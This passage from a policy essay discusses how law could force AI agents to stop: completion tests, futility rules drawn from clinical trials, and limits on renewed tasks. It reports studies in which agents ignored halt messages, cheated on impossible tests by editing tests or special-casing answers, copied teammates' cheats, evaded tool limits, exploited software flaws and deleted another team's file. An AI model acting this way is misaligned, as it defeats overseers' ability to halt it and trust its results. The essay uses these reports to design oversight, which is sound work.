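| Scheduled jobs | A search for cheaper rooms repeats every morning | Delete every schedule that the run created, including those on other companies' systems |
| Credentials | The agent's login to the payment system still works | Withdraw every login and key that the run received |
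| Operations in flight | A venue is still processing a booking request | Cancel the request if possible, or wait for the outcome and reverse it |

Withdrawing credentials gives some protection against mistakes elsewhere, since a sub-agent that the harness failed to stop can't pay for anything without a login. Each run needs its own credentials, because if forty booking runs shared one login, withdrawing it to stop one run would also stop the other thirty-nine. Withdrawing credentials can't stop a payment that the bank has already accepted.

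Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used open-source frameworks in July 2026 and found that they did not reliably prevent further effects. Khan counts an effect from the moment the tool can no longer take it back, such as when it hands an e-mail over for delivery. The tests used no language model, so the failures came from the frameworks themselves. Khan proposes routing every action through a gate outside the framework. This gate blocked all the failures measured in the tests, but it can't stop an action that bypasses it.

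A deployer could also ask the agent to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a June 2026 test that gave agents a routine server check and sent a halt message partway through. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of 40 runs. When the message appeared among the results of a command, they never mentioned it. When it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the message among the command results, stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

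These are older models, and newer ones may behave differently. The agents also still had work to do, unlike an agent that has passed its completion test. But a deployer doesn't have to rely on the model to stop. In a separate test with six models, Munirathinam had the harness end the loop as soon as the halt message appeared, and it stopped all 120 runs. When the models decided whether to stop, only 28 of 120 runs stopped. The harness result follows from the design, since the model never got another turn, and it covers only the loop that the harness controls.

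### Handing over unfinished work

Cutting an agent off can itself do harm. Suppose an agent is moving 40,000 customer records to a new database and reaches its time limit after 25,000. Staff may then update some records in the old database and others in the new one, leaving nobody sure which version is right. An agent that controls the cooling in a data centre can do damage if it just stops sending commands.

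Stopping at completion causes fewer such problems because the completion test can require that nothing is left half done. For the database, it could require that the new copy has all 40,000 records and that the old one no longer accepts changes. A time limit, a futility stop or an interruption can stop the agent at any moment, so the clause needs a closing procedure for those cases.

Under Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt messages, an agent should complete only the minimal step that leaves things in a safe state, then report what it did and why it stopped. People could disagree about what is minimal, so the deployer should list the closing steps before the run. The database agent might have ten minutes to finish or undo the current batch of records, lock the new database and send an engineer a list of what it moved. During that time, its login would allow only those actions.

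If the operator stops an agent because it is misbehaving, the agent shouldn't get the ten minutes. A separate program or the engineer would then have to carry out the closing steps, which is a reason to keep them simple.

For a standing job such as running the cooling system, the next run or a human operator has to take over before the agent stops. This successor should confirm that it has control, and the old run should then lose its access. The clause also needs a fallback in case no successor confirms, such as an alarm and a fixed cooling setting after fifteen minutes. Otherwise a deployer could keep the same run going indefinitely by never naming a successor.

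### What a regulator could inspect

A regulator could begin with the completion test, which the deployer would file before the run. Companies that don't want to reveal their sales targets or system details could instead file a cryptographic digest of the test. They would hand over the full text only during an inspection, when the regulator would recalculate the digest and check that it matches the one filed. Each filing should include the number of a single run, because a deployer could otherwise file ten different tests and later produce the one that fitted the result.

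Any later change to the run's log should be detectable. In Liu's experiment, each record contained a digest of the record before it. If someone edits record 200, its digest no longer matches the one stored in record 201. A deployer could hide an edit by recalculating every later digest, so it should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, who would notice if the chain changed.

Such a chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Liu notes that a crash at the wrong moment could have left a model call out of his log, although he found no sign that this happened. Log labels can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that OpenHands, a program for running coding agents, marks a run as "finished" when the model sends a message without a tool call, even though the program has a separate label for stuck runs. The log should therefore include the verifier's decision and the evidence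 for it.

That evidence lets an inspector repeat the test. For the invoices, the inspector could rerun the deterministic checks and have another accountant draw a new sample. The deployer would need to keep the ledger exactly as the agent submitted it, along with the bank statement and the certificate. Liu's published records omit the original text of the agent's proposals, so other researchers can reanalyse his results but can't score the certificates again.

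An inspector should also use test cases that the deployer hasn't seen. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. A deployer that knew the regulator's test cases could similarly adjust its verifier to handle those and little else.

To find activity after completion, the inspector could compare the log with records the deployer doesn't control, such as the model provider's bills and the bank's list of logins. Suppose the verifier accepted the ledger at 14:10 and the closing steps took until 14:20. The deployer would need to explain a model call at 16:00 under the same run number. Without run numbers on each call and login, the deployer could attribute that call to another job.

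This comparison can't show that an agent kept working after the job was done if the verifier didn't detect this at the time, because the log would show ordinary work until acceptance. To find such cases, the inspector needs copies of the ledger saved during the run. If Monday evening's copy already meets the clause's conditions on matching and differences, but the agent worked until Tuesday afternoon, the company would have to explain why nobody tested the ledger sooner.

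## Thresholds set out of reach

Saved copies of a ledger can expose a company that kept its agent working after the job was done, but they don't help if the company has set a test that its agent will never pass.

An unreachable threshold is one that an agent has no realistic chance of meeting within its limits and under the other rules for its work. There are three ways this can happen:

| Why the threshold is out of reach | Example for a customer support agent | How a regulator could find out |
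|---|---|---|
| It is impossible in principle | Resolve more tickets than customers send | Read the test |
| It is possible but far above any past result | Resolve 99.9% of tickets when the best comparable run reached 82% | Look at the records of earlier runs |
| The agent can meet it only by breaking another rule | Resolve every billing complaint when some customers will accept only a refund that company policy forbids | Read the test alongside the agent's other rules |

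Deployers can set unreachable thresholds in good faith. Mining companies do this when they set completion criteria that their sites never meet, and managers often set ambitious targets to encourage effort. But a deployer that wants its agent to keep running also has a reason to set an unreachable threshold. The filing would be formally valid because it states a measurable result and names a separate verifier. The verifier would honestly reject every result, so only the cap on time or spending would end the run, and the deployer may have chosen that cap too.

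### A target of 99.9 percent

Suppose a company considers its support agent finished once the agent has resolved at least 999 of the last 1,000 tickets. In the best comparable run, an agent resolved 82%. New tickets keep arriving, so the agent can always try again and never permanently fails the test.

The target is only about 18 percentage points above the record, but the share of unresolved tickets would have to fall from 18% to 0.1%, a 180-fold improvement. If the agent resolves each ticket with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of resolving at least 999 in a given block of 1,000 is

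*p*¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1,000 × (1 − *p*) × *p*⁹⁹⁹

| Share of tickets the agent normally resolves | Chance of passing on a given block of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 82% | Less than 1 in 10⁸³ |
| 95% | Less than 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 99% | 0.05% |
| 99.5% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 74% |

Even an agent that normally resolved 99% of tickets would meet the target on only about one block in 2,000. The target may also be impossible for any honest agent to meet. If 2% of customers ask for something the company can't provide, an honest agent can resolve at most 98% of tickets. The agent could then meet the target only by granting forbidden refunds or marking unresolved tickets as resolved.

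### Evidence of feasibility

A regulator could require the deployer to file evidence that the threshold is within reach. For the support agent, this could include:

- **Past results.** The company would file the results of all comparable runs, because the best of twenty may have been lucky.
- **A ceiling.** Staff would read a random sample of old tickets and count those that no agent could have resolved. If 14 out of 200 needed a refund that policy forbids, the ceiling would be about 93%.
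- **A trial under the same rules.** A human team that resolved 99% of tickets with the power to give any refund wouldn't show what an agent without that power can do.

The regulator shouldn't treat the record as a maximum. A company that has just replaced its model may have good reason to expect 88% when the old one reached 82%. It could file a higher threshold if it explained what had changed and supplied results from a short trial.

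New kinds of work have no track record from which to set a threshold. The deployer could run a pilot first, of say 100 tickets, that ends at a fixed limit, and use the results to set the threshold for the main run. But a pilot wouldn't help if the job were to prove a theorem that nobody has proved, since failure on the first day is little evidence that the agent will still be failing on the thirtieth. Banning such work because nobody can show that it is feasible would help prevent sham targets, but losing the work would be a serious loss.

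Expert forecasts are also a weak form of evidence. *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials* (Sully, Julious and Nicholl, 2014) examined 33 British medical trials. The trials' designers had planned to recruit enough patients for at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect they hoped for, if it was real. Only eight trials found an effect that large. Medical trials exist to answer open questions, so a disappointing result isn't a planning error. Still, if careful researchers often expect more than they find, a regulator can't rely on a forecast filed before an agent's run. It also needs a way to end the run when the forecast proves wrong.

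### Agents that face an impossible test

An agent with an unreachable threshold may do worse than waste money. If no honest result will pass, it can still pass by cheating.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made an early measurement of how often agents cheat when they can't pass a test honestly. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the automated tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, an agent might have to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while the altered test requires the function to report that 7 isn't prime. They told agents to follow the instructions and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating, so its pass rate was its cheating rate.

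In one version, the researchers changed the expected answer in a single test. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. On real software projects from SWE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases with the changed test and 54% with the contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems with a changed test, it cheated in 2.9%.

Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others added a special case to the code ("if the number is 7, answer no"), or redefined what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing but left the other methods available. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the ordinary tasks.

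The wording of the instructions also mattered. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the larger projects, it still cheated 54% of the time under strict instructions.

Zhong and colleagues had more success when they let an agent end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A completion clause could easily include such an exit, but a deployer couldn't count on every model to use it.

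A regulator could check that a threshold is feasible by asking for at least one honest result that passes. The researchers in the experiment did the reverse, keeping an altered SWE-bench test only after confirming that the known correct solution failed it. Reading a test may not be enough to tell whether it can be passed, because 8.8% of the single-change tests that a model had written to be impossible turned out to be passable.

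### Newer evidence on cheating

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are now old. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, covers current ones. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

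These figures can't show whether agents have improved since *ImpossibleBench*, because Gray Swan's tasks can be done honestly. An agent that rarely cheats on such tasks might still cheat when it can't succeed honestly. One of the tracker's examples, which Faisal describes, shows how a simple target can lead an agent to break another rule. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

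Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes individual cases but gives no rate. In some, Claude got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. In others, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

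*Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task* (Neely, 2026) connects the cases to stopping, since Claude sometimes worked around a restriction instead of ending its work when it couldn't finish an evaluation as set. A threshold that an agent can reach only by breaking a rule carries this risk, although the four categories alone don't show how many of the tasks were impossible. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a clearer case, in which a model facing a test that was accidentally impossible tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems.

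Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. If a company's support agents can read one another's tickets, an unreachable threshold in one run could therefore lead to cheating in others.

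### Stopping rules in clinical trials

The remedy for an unreachable threshold is a futility stop, a rule that ends a run when it is unlikely to succeed. The deployer can write the rule before the run, and it works whether the threshold was set out of reach deliberately or by mistake.

The simplest rule for the support agent is to check whether the target is still mathematically possible. If the test covers a fixed block of 1,000 tickets instead of the latest 1,000, the agent can't reach 999 once two tickets have gone unresolved. At a success rate of 82%, this would happen after about eleven tickets on average (2 ÷ 0.18). A regulator could therefore defeat many sham targets by requiring a fixed block. But a more moderate threshold would become impossible to reach much later, so the rule also has to consider how likely the agent is to reach it.

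Medical researchers have long used rules for stopping trials early. They often examine the results before a trial ends, and can stop if the treatment clearly works, clearly harms patients or is unlikely to show a benefit. *CONFIRM*, the protocol for a trial of the cancer drug nivolumab, requires a p-value below 0.001 to stop for either benefit or harm, a result that would be very unlikely if the drug made no difference. It also plans futility checks after about 25%, 46% and 73% of the expected events.

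An independent committee usually reviews the data, because people running a trial may hope that it succeeds, and knowing the early results could influence how they treat patients. *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, the protocol for a trial of drugs to prevent blood clots, has the committee approve the stopping plan before it sees which group is doing better. The committee can then recommend stopping to a second independent committee, which decides. The first committee can also recommend stopping for safety at any time, without a statistical threshold.

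*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, asks researchers to state the stopping guidelines, who will see the early results and who makes the final decision. A completion clause for an agent could specify the same details. However, Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) found in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* that trial protocols often leave stopping guidelines vague or omit them.

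### How to calculate futility

Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025) explain the main statistical methods in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*. One is conditional power, the chance that a trial will succeed given its results so far, which depends heavily on what one assumes about the remaining patients. They also describe reverse conditional power, the chance of seeing early results this bad in a trial that will go on to succeed by the narrowest margin.

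The same methods can be adapted to the support agent. Suppose the company has lowered its threshold to 850 of 1,000 tickets and forecast that the agent would resolve 88%. After 200 tickets, the agent has resolved 160, or 80%, so it must resolve 690 of the remaining 800 to reach the threshold.

| Method | Result for the support agent | Decision | Chance that a trial misses a real benefit (10% with no futility checks) |
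|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the current rate of 80% continues | Chance of reaching 850 is below 1 in 100,000 | Stop | 31% with six checks |
| Assume the original forecast of 88% | Chance of reaching 850 is about 94% | Continue | At most 12.5%, however often one checks |
| Reverse conditional power | A run ending at exactly 850 would start this badly about 2% of the time | Stop | 11% with six checks |

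The conditional power rule stops the work when the chance of success falls to 20%, and the reverse conditional power rule stops it when reverse conditional power falls to 2.5%. The figures in the last column come from Ortega‐Villa and colleagues' calculations for medical trials and wouldn't apply exactly to agents.

For medical trials, they recommend using the original forecast in the main calculation because early results vary so much. A dishonest deployer could exploit this by filing an optimistic forecast and continuing to use it. In the example, an agent that resolved 88% of tickets would start this badly only about once in a thousand runs, yet a calculation using the original forecast would still let the agent continue. Reverse conditional power seems a better choice for a law on agents because it needs no forecast and seldom stops trials that would have succeeded.

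The reason a run stops also affects what it shows about the threshold. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues distinguish between stopping a trial because the treatment doesn't work and stopping because the trial can't show whether it works. In one COVID-19 trial, only five of the 558 patients who started treatment had any of the outcomes the researchers were counting, which was too little data to judge the drugs. Similarly, if a support agent fails because the customer database is offline, the run should end, but its results wouldn't show that the threshold was too high.

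### Agents that recognise failure and continue

A deployer could let the agent decide when further work is futile, since it sees every result as it arrives. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents act on such evidence. They gave seven agents a search tool and questions that each required two facts. In some runs the tool failed and returned only paragraphs about unrelated subjects. Each agent had a budget of eight actions.

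After each search, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that the question couldn't affect the original run. The agents called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the harness made it answer, it was right on 114.

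Giving agents more information didn't reliably help. When told their budget, the smaller models waited until their last action to answer, so doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Agents followed a written stopping rule only partly, if at all.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents stop because of the evidence or because of how many steps they have taken. At the same step, they compared runs in which the agent had judged every result useless with runs in which it had already found something useful. An agent that responds to accumulating failure should stop more often in the first group. Without added instructions, the four general-purpose open models stopped 2 to 11 percentage points less often in that group. Only Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence without such instructions.

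Stopping followed the evidence for every model only when the harness forced the agent to answer after five useless results in a row. That follows from the design, but the rule also raised every model's success rate when the tool failed, from 40% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 5.

In this study, stopping meant giving up on a tool and answering from memory, which isn't quite the same as a futility stop. Claude Haiku 4.5's forced answers were wrong about 60% of the time, so a support agent that reaches a futility stop should hand its open tickets to a person instead of sending customers its best guess. The agent's judgement is still useful because the harness can count its verdicts and act on them.

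### The cost of stopping too early

Any futility rule will sometimes end work that would have succeeded. In the LUME-Lung 2 trial of a lung cancer drug, the monitoring committee recommended in March 2011 that researchers stop enrolling patients, when the chance of success was 10% if the current trend continued. Researchers kept following the patients already in the trial, and in 2012 the results showed a statistically significant benefit. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that the chance would have been 62% under the original forecast. The early check used different assessors from the final analysis, which may explain part of the reversal.

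Sully and colleagues found more favourable results when they simulated a single futility check in their 33 trials, using the original forecasts. If the check came at 75% of planned recruitment and stopped trials with less than a 30% chance of success, ten unsuccessful trials would have ended early and 807 fewer patients would have taken part. No successful trial would have been stopped, but only four successful trials reached the check, too few to show that wrongful stops are rare. A check at 50% would have stopped no trials. Early checks can save the most work, but when forecasts are this optimistic, there may be too little evidence by then to justify stopping.

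Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their rule rarely did much harm when the search tool recovered, because it waited for five useless results and the tool recovered after at most three. When they delayed the recovery, the rule could stop the agent just before the tool started working again. A legislator therefore couldn't set one failure limit for all agents, since a website may recover in a minute while a supplier may take a week to reply.

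Mistakenly stopping an agent should usually do less harm than mistakenly stopping a medical trial. If the harness has saved the tickets and the results so far, a person who isn't responsible for the target can review the record and let the run resume. Neely accepts that a hard stop at the wrong moment is a failure too, but treats that as a reason to plan the recovery in advance. Planning helps less when the opportunity disappears. If a futility rule stops a booking agent ten minutes before an airline releases cheaper seats, the seats may be gone by the time anyone reviews the decision.

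## Tasks renewed without end

A deployer can start another run after one ends, whether it ended in success or in a futility stop. A renewal is a new run or target that serves the same purpose as one that has ended. If renewals are unlimited, a deployer can obey every duty in the proposed rule and still keep an agent working all year.

Suppose a chain of gyms has an agent that writes to former members and offers them discounts to come back. Its completion test is 20 returning members, and the law caps each run at 30 days. The company could keep the agent going in any of these ways:

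- It restarts the same task. The twentieth member rejoins on a Tuesday, and on Wednesday the company starts a new run with the same instructions.
- It raises the target after each success, from 20 members to 25 and then 30, much as Simon's aspiration levels rise when good options are easy to find.
- It splits the aim into small tasks. One run ranks the former members, another drafts the letters, a third sends them and a fourth answers the replies. Each finishes within a day, and none of the four completion tests mentions winning anybody back.
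- It replaces the agent. A newer model takes over under a new name, with the old agent's notes, e-mail account and list of prospects.

An inspector who compared the instructions would notice a restarted task or a rising target. To notice a replacement or an aim split across runs, the inspector would also need to know the purpose of the runs and what each one inherited.

### Agents that restart themselves

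A scheduler, a program that launches other programs at set times, can start the gym company's agent at eight every morning until somebody deletes the entry. The harness can also start a run in response to an event, such as a member cancelling.

A language model does nothing between calls, even in an agent that appears to be always on. One way to keep such an agent going is a heartbeat, in which the harness calls the model at short intervals with its standing instructions and its notes from last time, and prompts it to check whether anything needs doing. If nothing does, the agent stays idle until the next interval.

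In a goal-driven agent, the harness compares the result with the goal whenever the model sends a closing message. If the result falls short, the harness adds the goal to the text again and calls the model for another round. This is still one run as long as the goal stays the same. The task is renewed when the harness or the agent sets a new goal after the agent has met the old one.

An agent with access to the scheduler can schedule its own next run before it halts. The duty to halt covers runs that the agent schedules but not a schedule that the deployer set up beforehand, so a single decision by the deployer can keep renewing a task for years.

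Heartbeats also make a cap on run length almost meaningless. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes does so 17,520 times a year. If each waking counts as a run and lasts a minute, the agent works for 292 hours in total, or about twelve days, and no run comes near 30 days. Each run even has an easy completion test, which is that nothing on the list needs doing.

### Repetition that isn't renewal

A company that uses an agent to pay its staff every month also repeats a task, with the same wording and bank account each time, and a sensible law would allow this. One way to tell payroll from the gym's renewals is to ask whether the agent could have done the new run's work during the last one. The payroll agent couldn't have paid November's wages in October, because nobody had yet worked the hours. The gym's agent could have written to most of the former members earlier if its target had been higher,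 because they were in the database from the first day.

This question doesn't settle every case. Some members leave every month, so the gym could start a run for each month's leavers, which would look much more like payroll. Monitoring a server would also count as honest repetition, even though the job goes on all year, because Tuesday's monitoring can't be done on Monday. The question identifies work that a deployer has split up to get around a limit, but it doesn't determine how long a standing job should continue, even one that the deployer has divided into episodes.

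### Twelve runs of 29 days

Suppose the gym's agent starts on 1 January 2027, works for 29 days, rests for one day and starts again on 31 January. If the company repeats this cycle, the twelfth run ends on 25 December. By then the agent has worked for 348 days and rested for 11, and every run has been one day under the 30-day limit.

A law can prevent this only if it treats the twelve runs as one task, and for that it needs a definition of "the same task". Each of the obvious candidates misses some renewals and catches some innocent work:

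| Two runs are the same task if they share | How the gym could avoid the definition | What the definition would wrongly catch |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ask for "20 returning members" in January and "2% fewer lapsed memberships" in February | Twelve monthly payroll runs |
| Purpose | Describe each purpose narrowly, such as winning back members under 30 in Leeds | Unrelated jobs, if an official reads the purpose as broadly as "helping the business grow" |
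| Accounts | Give each run a new login and e-mail address | An invoice agent and a payroll agent that use the same bank login |
| Beneficiary | Have a subsidiary or a marketing contractor deploy every other run | Every agent the company uses |

Using shared accounts to identify repeated tasks also conflicts with good security, because a deployer who gave each run its own credentials would appear never to repeat a task.

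Purpose is the closest of the four to what the law is meant to cover, but the deployer writes the description of it. An inspector could instead judge purpose from what the runs did. If January's and February's letters went to people on the same list and made the same kind of offer, the two runs probably had the same purpose, even if the deployer described them differently.

The law could also treat the four features as evidence, without making any of them decisive. Two runs that do similar work for the same deployer would count as one task unless the deployer showed otherwise. The gym would have to explain why February's work was new. For payroll, a list of the hours worked that month would be enough to show that the work was new.

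### Fixed-term contracts in the European Union

Employers can similarly keep someone on temporary contracts for years. EU Directive 1999/70/EC, which gives effect to an agreement between European employers' organisations and trade unions, is meant to prevent this. The agreement defines a fixed-term contract as one that ends on a certain date, when a certain task is complete or when a certain event occurs. These endings correspond closely to an agent's time limit, completion test and other stopping conditions.

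Unless a member state already has equivalent protection, it must adopt at least one of three controls on successive contracts:

1. The employer needs an objective reason for each renewal.
2. The contracts may not exceed a maximum total duration.
3. The employer may renew only a certain number of times.

Kamanabrou (2017) describes this clause as a loosely worded compromise between flexibility and security, and finds that member states have followed different models. The agreement also lets each state decide when contracts count as "successive".

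The European Court of Justice's *Adeneler and Others* (2006) concerned the limits of that freedom. Eighteen people, including vets, technicians and secretaries, had worked for the Greek Milk Organisation on a series of eight-month contracts. They returned to the same posts each time, after gaps ranging from 22 days to almost eleven months. They argued that they were doing permanent work and asked a Greek court to treat their contracts as permanent.

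Under a Greek decree, successive contracts were presumed to cover permanent needs if they lasted more than two years in total, or if the employer renewed them more than three times within two years. The contracts then became permanent unless the employer proved otherwise. But contracts counted as successive only if they were at most 20 working days apart.

The Court ruled that this definition was incompatible with the agreement. An employer could defeat the protection by waiting 21 working days before each new contract, however many years the worker had spent in the job. The Court added that workers would often have no choice but to accept such breaks.

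The court didn't say how long the gap between contracts had to be. By then Greece had changed its rules. For private employers, contracts up to 45 days apart now counted as successive, and companies in the same group counted as one employer. In the public sector, similar contracts had to be at least three months apart unless there was an objective reason, and there could never be more than three in a row.

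A longer gap would limit how much a single agent could work. If the law linked runs up to 45 days apart, the gym could wait 46 days between its 29-day runs, and the agent would work 29 days in every 75, or 39% of the time. But three agents taking turns could cover the whole year. An idle agent costs its deployer almost nothing, while a worker left without pay for 46 days may find another job. A gap rule for agents would therefore have to apply to the work and the deployer, regardless of which agent was used.

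The Court also said that an objective reason must consist of "precise and concrete circumstances" of the activity in question, such as the nature of the tasks. A general law that permits or requires temporary contracts isn't enough, because nobody could then check whether the renewal met a genuine need. By the same reasoning, a gym couldn't justify its second run by saying that the law allows runs of up to 30 days.

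In *Kücük* (C-586/10), the Court accepted that the same reason can be genuine each time a contract is renewed. The case concerned a worker in Germany who had 13 contracts in 11 years. Brightmine's *Kücük v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen [2012] IRLR 697 ECJ* (2012) reports the ruling that such a series didn't in itself breach the directive. The employer needed temporary replacements for absent staff. According to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, a need for replacements can justify renewal even if it is recurring or permanent and the employer could have met it by hiring permanent staff. National courts have to examine the facts of each case.

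A Spanish case shows the limit of this tolerance. Hodgson, an employment lawyer at DLA Piper, describes a nurse at a Madrid hospital who was first hired for under six months to provide temporary or extraordinary services. The hospital then renewed her appointment seven times under identical contracts. The Court held that the hospital couldn't use such contracts for permanent tasks that belong to its ordinary staff. Agence Europe reports that the hospital used the renewals to cope with a structural shortage of posts.

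The difference between the two cases is therefore whether the need was really temporary each time, not how many renewals there were. The German employer renewed more often than the Spanish one. An agent that answers customer mail whenever a member of staff is ill could have thirteen short runs in a year, each with a good reason. If it had the same thirteen runs because the company had never hired enough people, it would be doing a permanent job.

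A limit on renewals also doesn't prevent an employer from keeping a worker for years on a single temporary contract. Mondaq describes another Spanish worker, whose temporary contract was to last until the employer filled the post permanently. The employer dismissed her after 16 years. It never had to renew the contract, because it controlled the event that was supposed to end it. A deployer can likewise keep an agent running without renewing its task if the completion test depends on the deployer's own decision, such as "until the company appoints a new sales manager".

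The comparison with employment does not extend to the remedy. The directive protects workers from insecurity, so a country may respond to abuse by making the job permanent. Making an agent's run permanent would reward the deployer for breaking the rule. The law would instead have to end the run, or require the deployer to declare the work a standing job and accept the controls that apply to one.

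### National emergencies in the United States

American presidents have renewed some emergency powers for decades under a law meant to make them expire. Declaring a national emergency gives the president powers that other laws reserve for emergencies. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends each emergency after a year unless the president publishes a notice that it continues, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains. Section 1622 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

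According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, the law's drafters didn't foresee that each president would renew existing emergencies every year. It counts 48 emergencies in force. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it annually. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, reports that in September 2026 Trump again renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of September 2001.

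The reasons for renewal can stay the same while events change. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), dated 3 November, extended the 1979 emergency into its 48th year. It justified this by saying that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries were still carrying out agreements from January 1981. Biden (2024) and Trump (2025) used the same sentence in their notices. Yet by the end of November 2026 the United States was blockading Iran, and PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade* (2026) described power cuts and a record low for the currency.

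The sentence was true in all three years and would remain true until the two countries had normal relations. Each time, it would have satisfied a rule that required only a true reason.

In January 2025, President Trump declared a national emergency over energy supplies. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026) extended it because the country "continues to need" a reliable and affordable supply. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, objects that the president offered no additional explanation. Every country always needs energy, so the same notice could go out each January. In the terms of the Greek case, this is a permanent need, which can't by itself show that a temporary measure should continue.

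Congress can rarely stop a renewal. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. As Diamond explains, Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to overcome a presidential veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency at the southern border, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The duty to meet every six months doesn't change this, because Congress only has to consider a vote.

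The official numbering of emergencies also shows how hard it is to decide when two measures are the same. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists six separate emergencies titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", declared between 1983 and 2001. Several would look brief if counted separately, but counting all six as one because they share a title would make a single emergency more than forty years old, even though none of them was in force between July 1985 and September 1990.

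The list also includes an emergency that the president clearly replaced. It protected Russian property connected with uranium from nuclear weapons and expired in June 2013, but a year earlier he had declared a new one that in practice protected the same property. Someone who checked only whether the first had expired would have concluded that the system worked.

Even the automatic ending may go unnoticed. A second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but the Brennan Center still lists it as a single emergency. The Center found no sign that any president had ended or continued another emergency, declared in 1980.

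### A clock that runs across renewals

One control for agents is a cumulative clock, which adds up all the runs that belong to the same task. It corresponds to the maximum total duration in the EU directive. Its effect depends on what it counts, as three deployments show:

| Deployment | Longest run | Hours of work in a year | Days with any work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payroll, four hours each time | 4 hours | 48 | 12 |
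| The gym's twelve 29-day runs | 29 days | 8,352 | 348 |
| A one-minute heartbeat every 30 minutes | 1 minute | 292 | 365 |

A 30-day cap on each run affects none of the three, and a cap of 500 hours a year would not affect the heartbeat. Counting the days on which an agent does any work separates payroll from the other two. If the law allowed 90 such days in any 365, the gym's agent would reach the limit on 3 April, while payroll would always stay well below it.

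Limiting the number of renewals works less well. It suits employment contracts, which usually last for months, but a heartbeat agent would exceed any reasonable limit within days. A deployer could also stay under the limit by making each run longer.

The main objection to the clock is that it would stop useful standing jobs. An agent that checks payments for fraud every day would reach its 90th day on 31 March, and switching it off would mainly let more fraud go undetected. Reaching the limit should therefore trigger a decision about whether to continue, with a halt as the default. The clock also needs a definition of what counts as the same task, which raises all the difficulties described above. If the clock applied to each agent separately, four agents could take turns at the same task for 360 days.

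### A fresh decision by a named person

When a task reaches its time limit, the law could require a named person to decide whether the work continues. At the gym, the head of marketing might have to sign a statement before the next run could start. A schedule could then no longer keep renewing the work without anyone's attention, and a regulator would know whom to ask.

Approval can become automatic, as it has for national emergencies. The president uses the emergency powers and also decides whether to keep them, and can renew them with little effort by publishing a notice. The head of marketing would be in a similar position if their bonus depended on returning members.

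Requiring approval less often could also make each approval more thorough, because there would be fewer to review. A company with 200 agents that each needed approval every 30 days would have about 2,400 renewals a year, or roughly ten per working day, and few people would read the tenth carefully. With a 90-day period there would be about three a day, or fewer if payroll and similar jobs never reached the limit.

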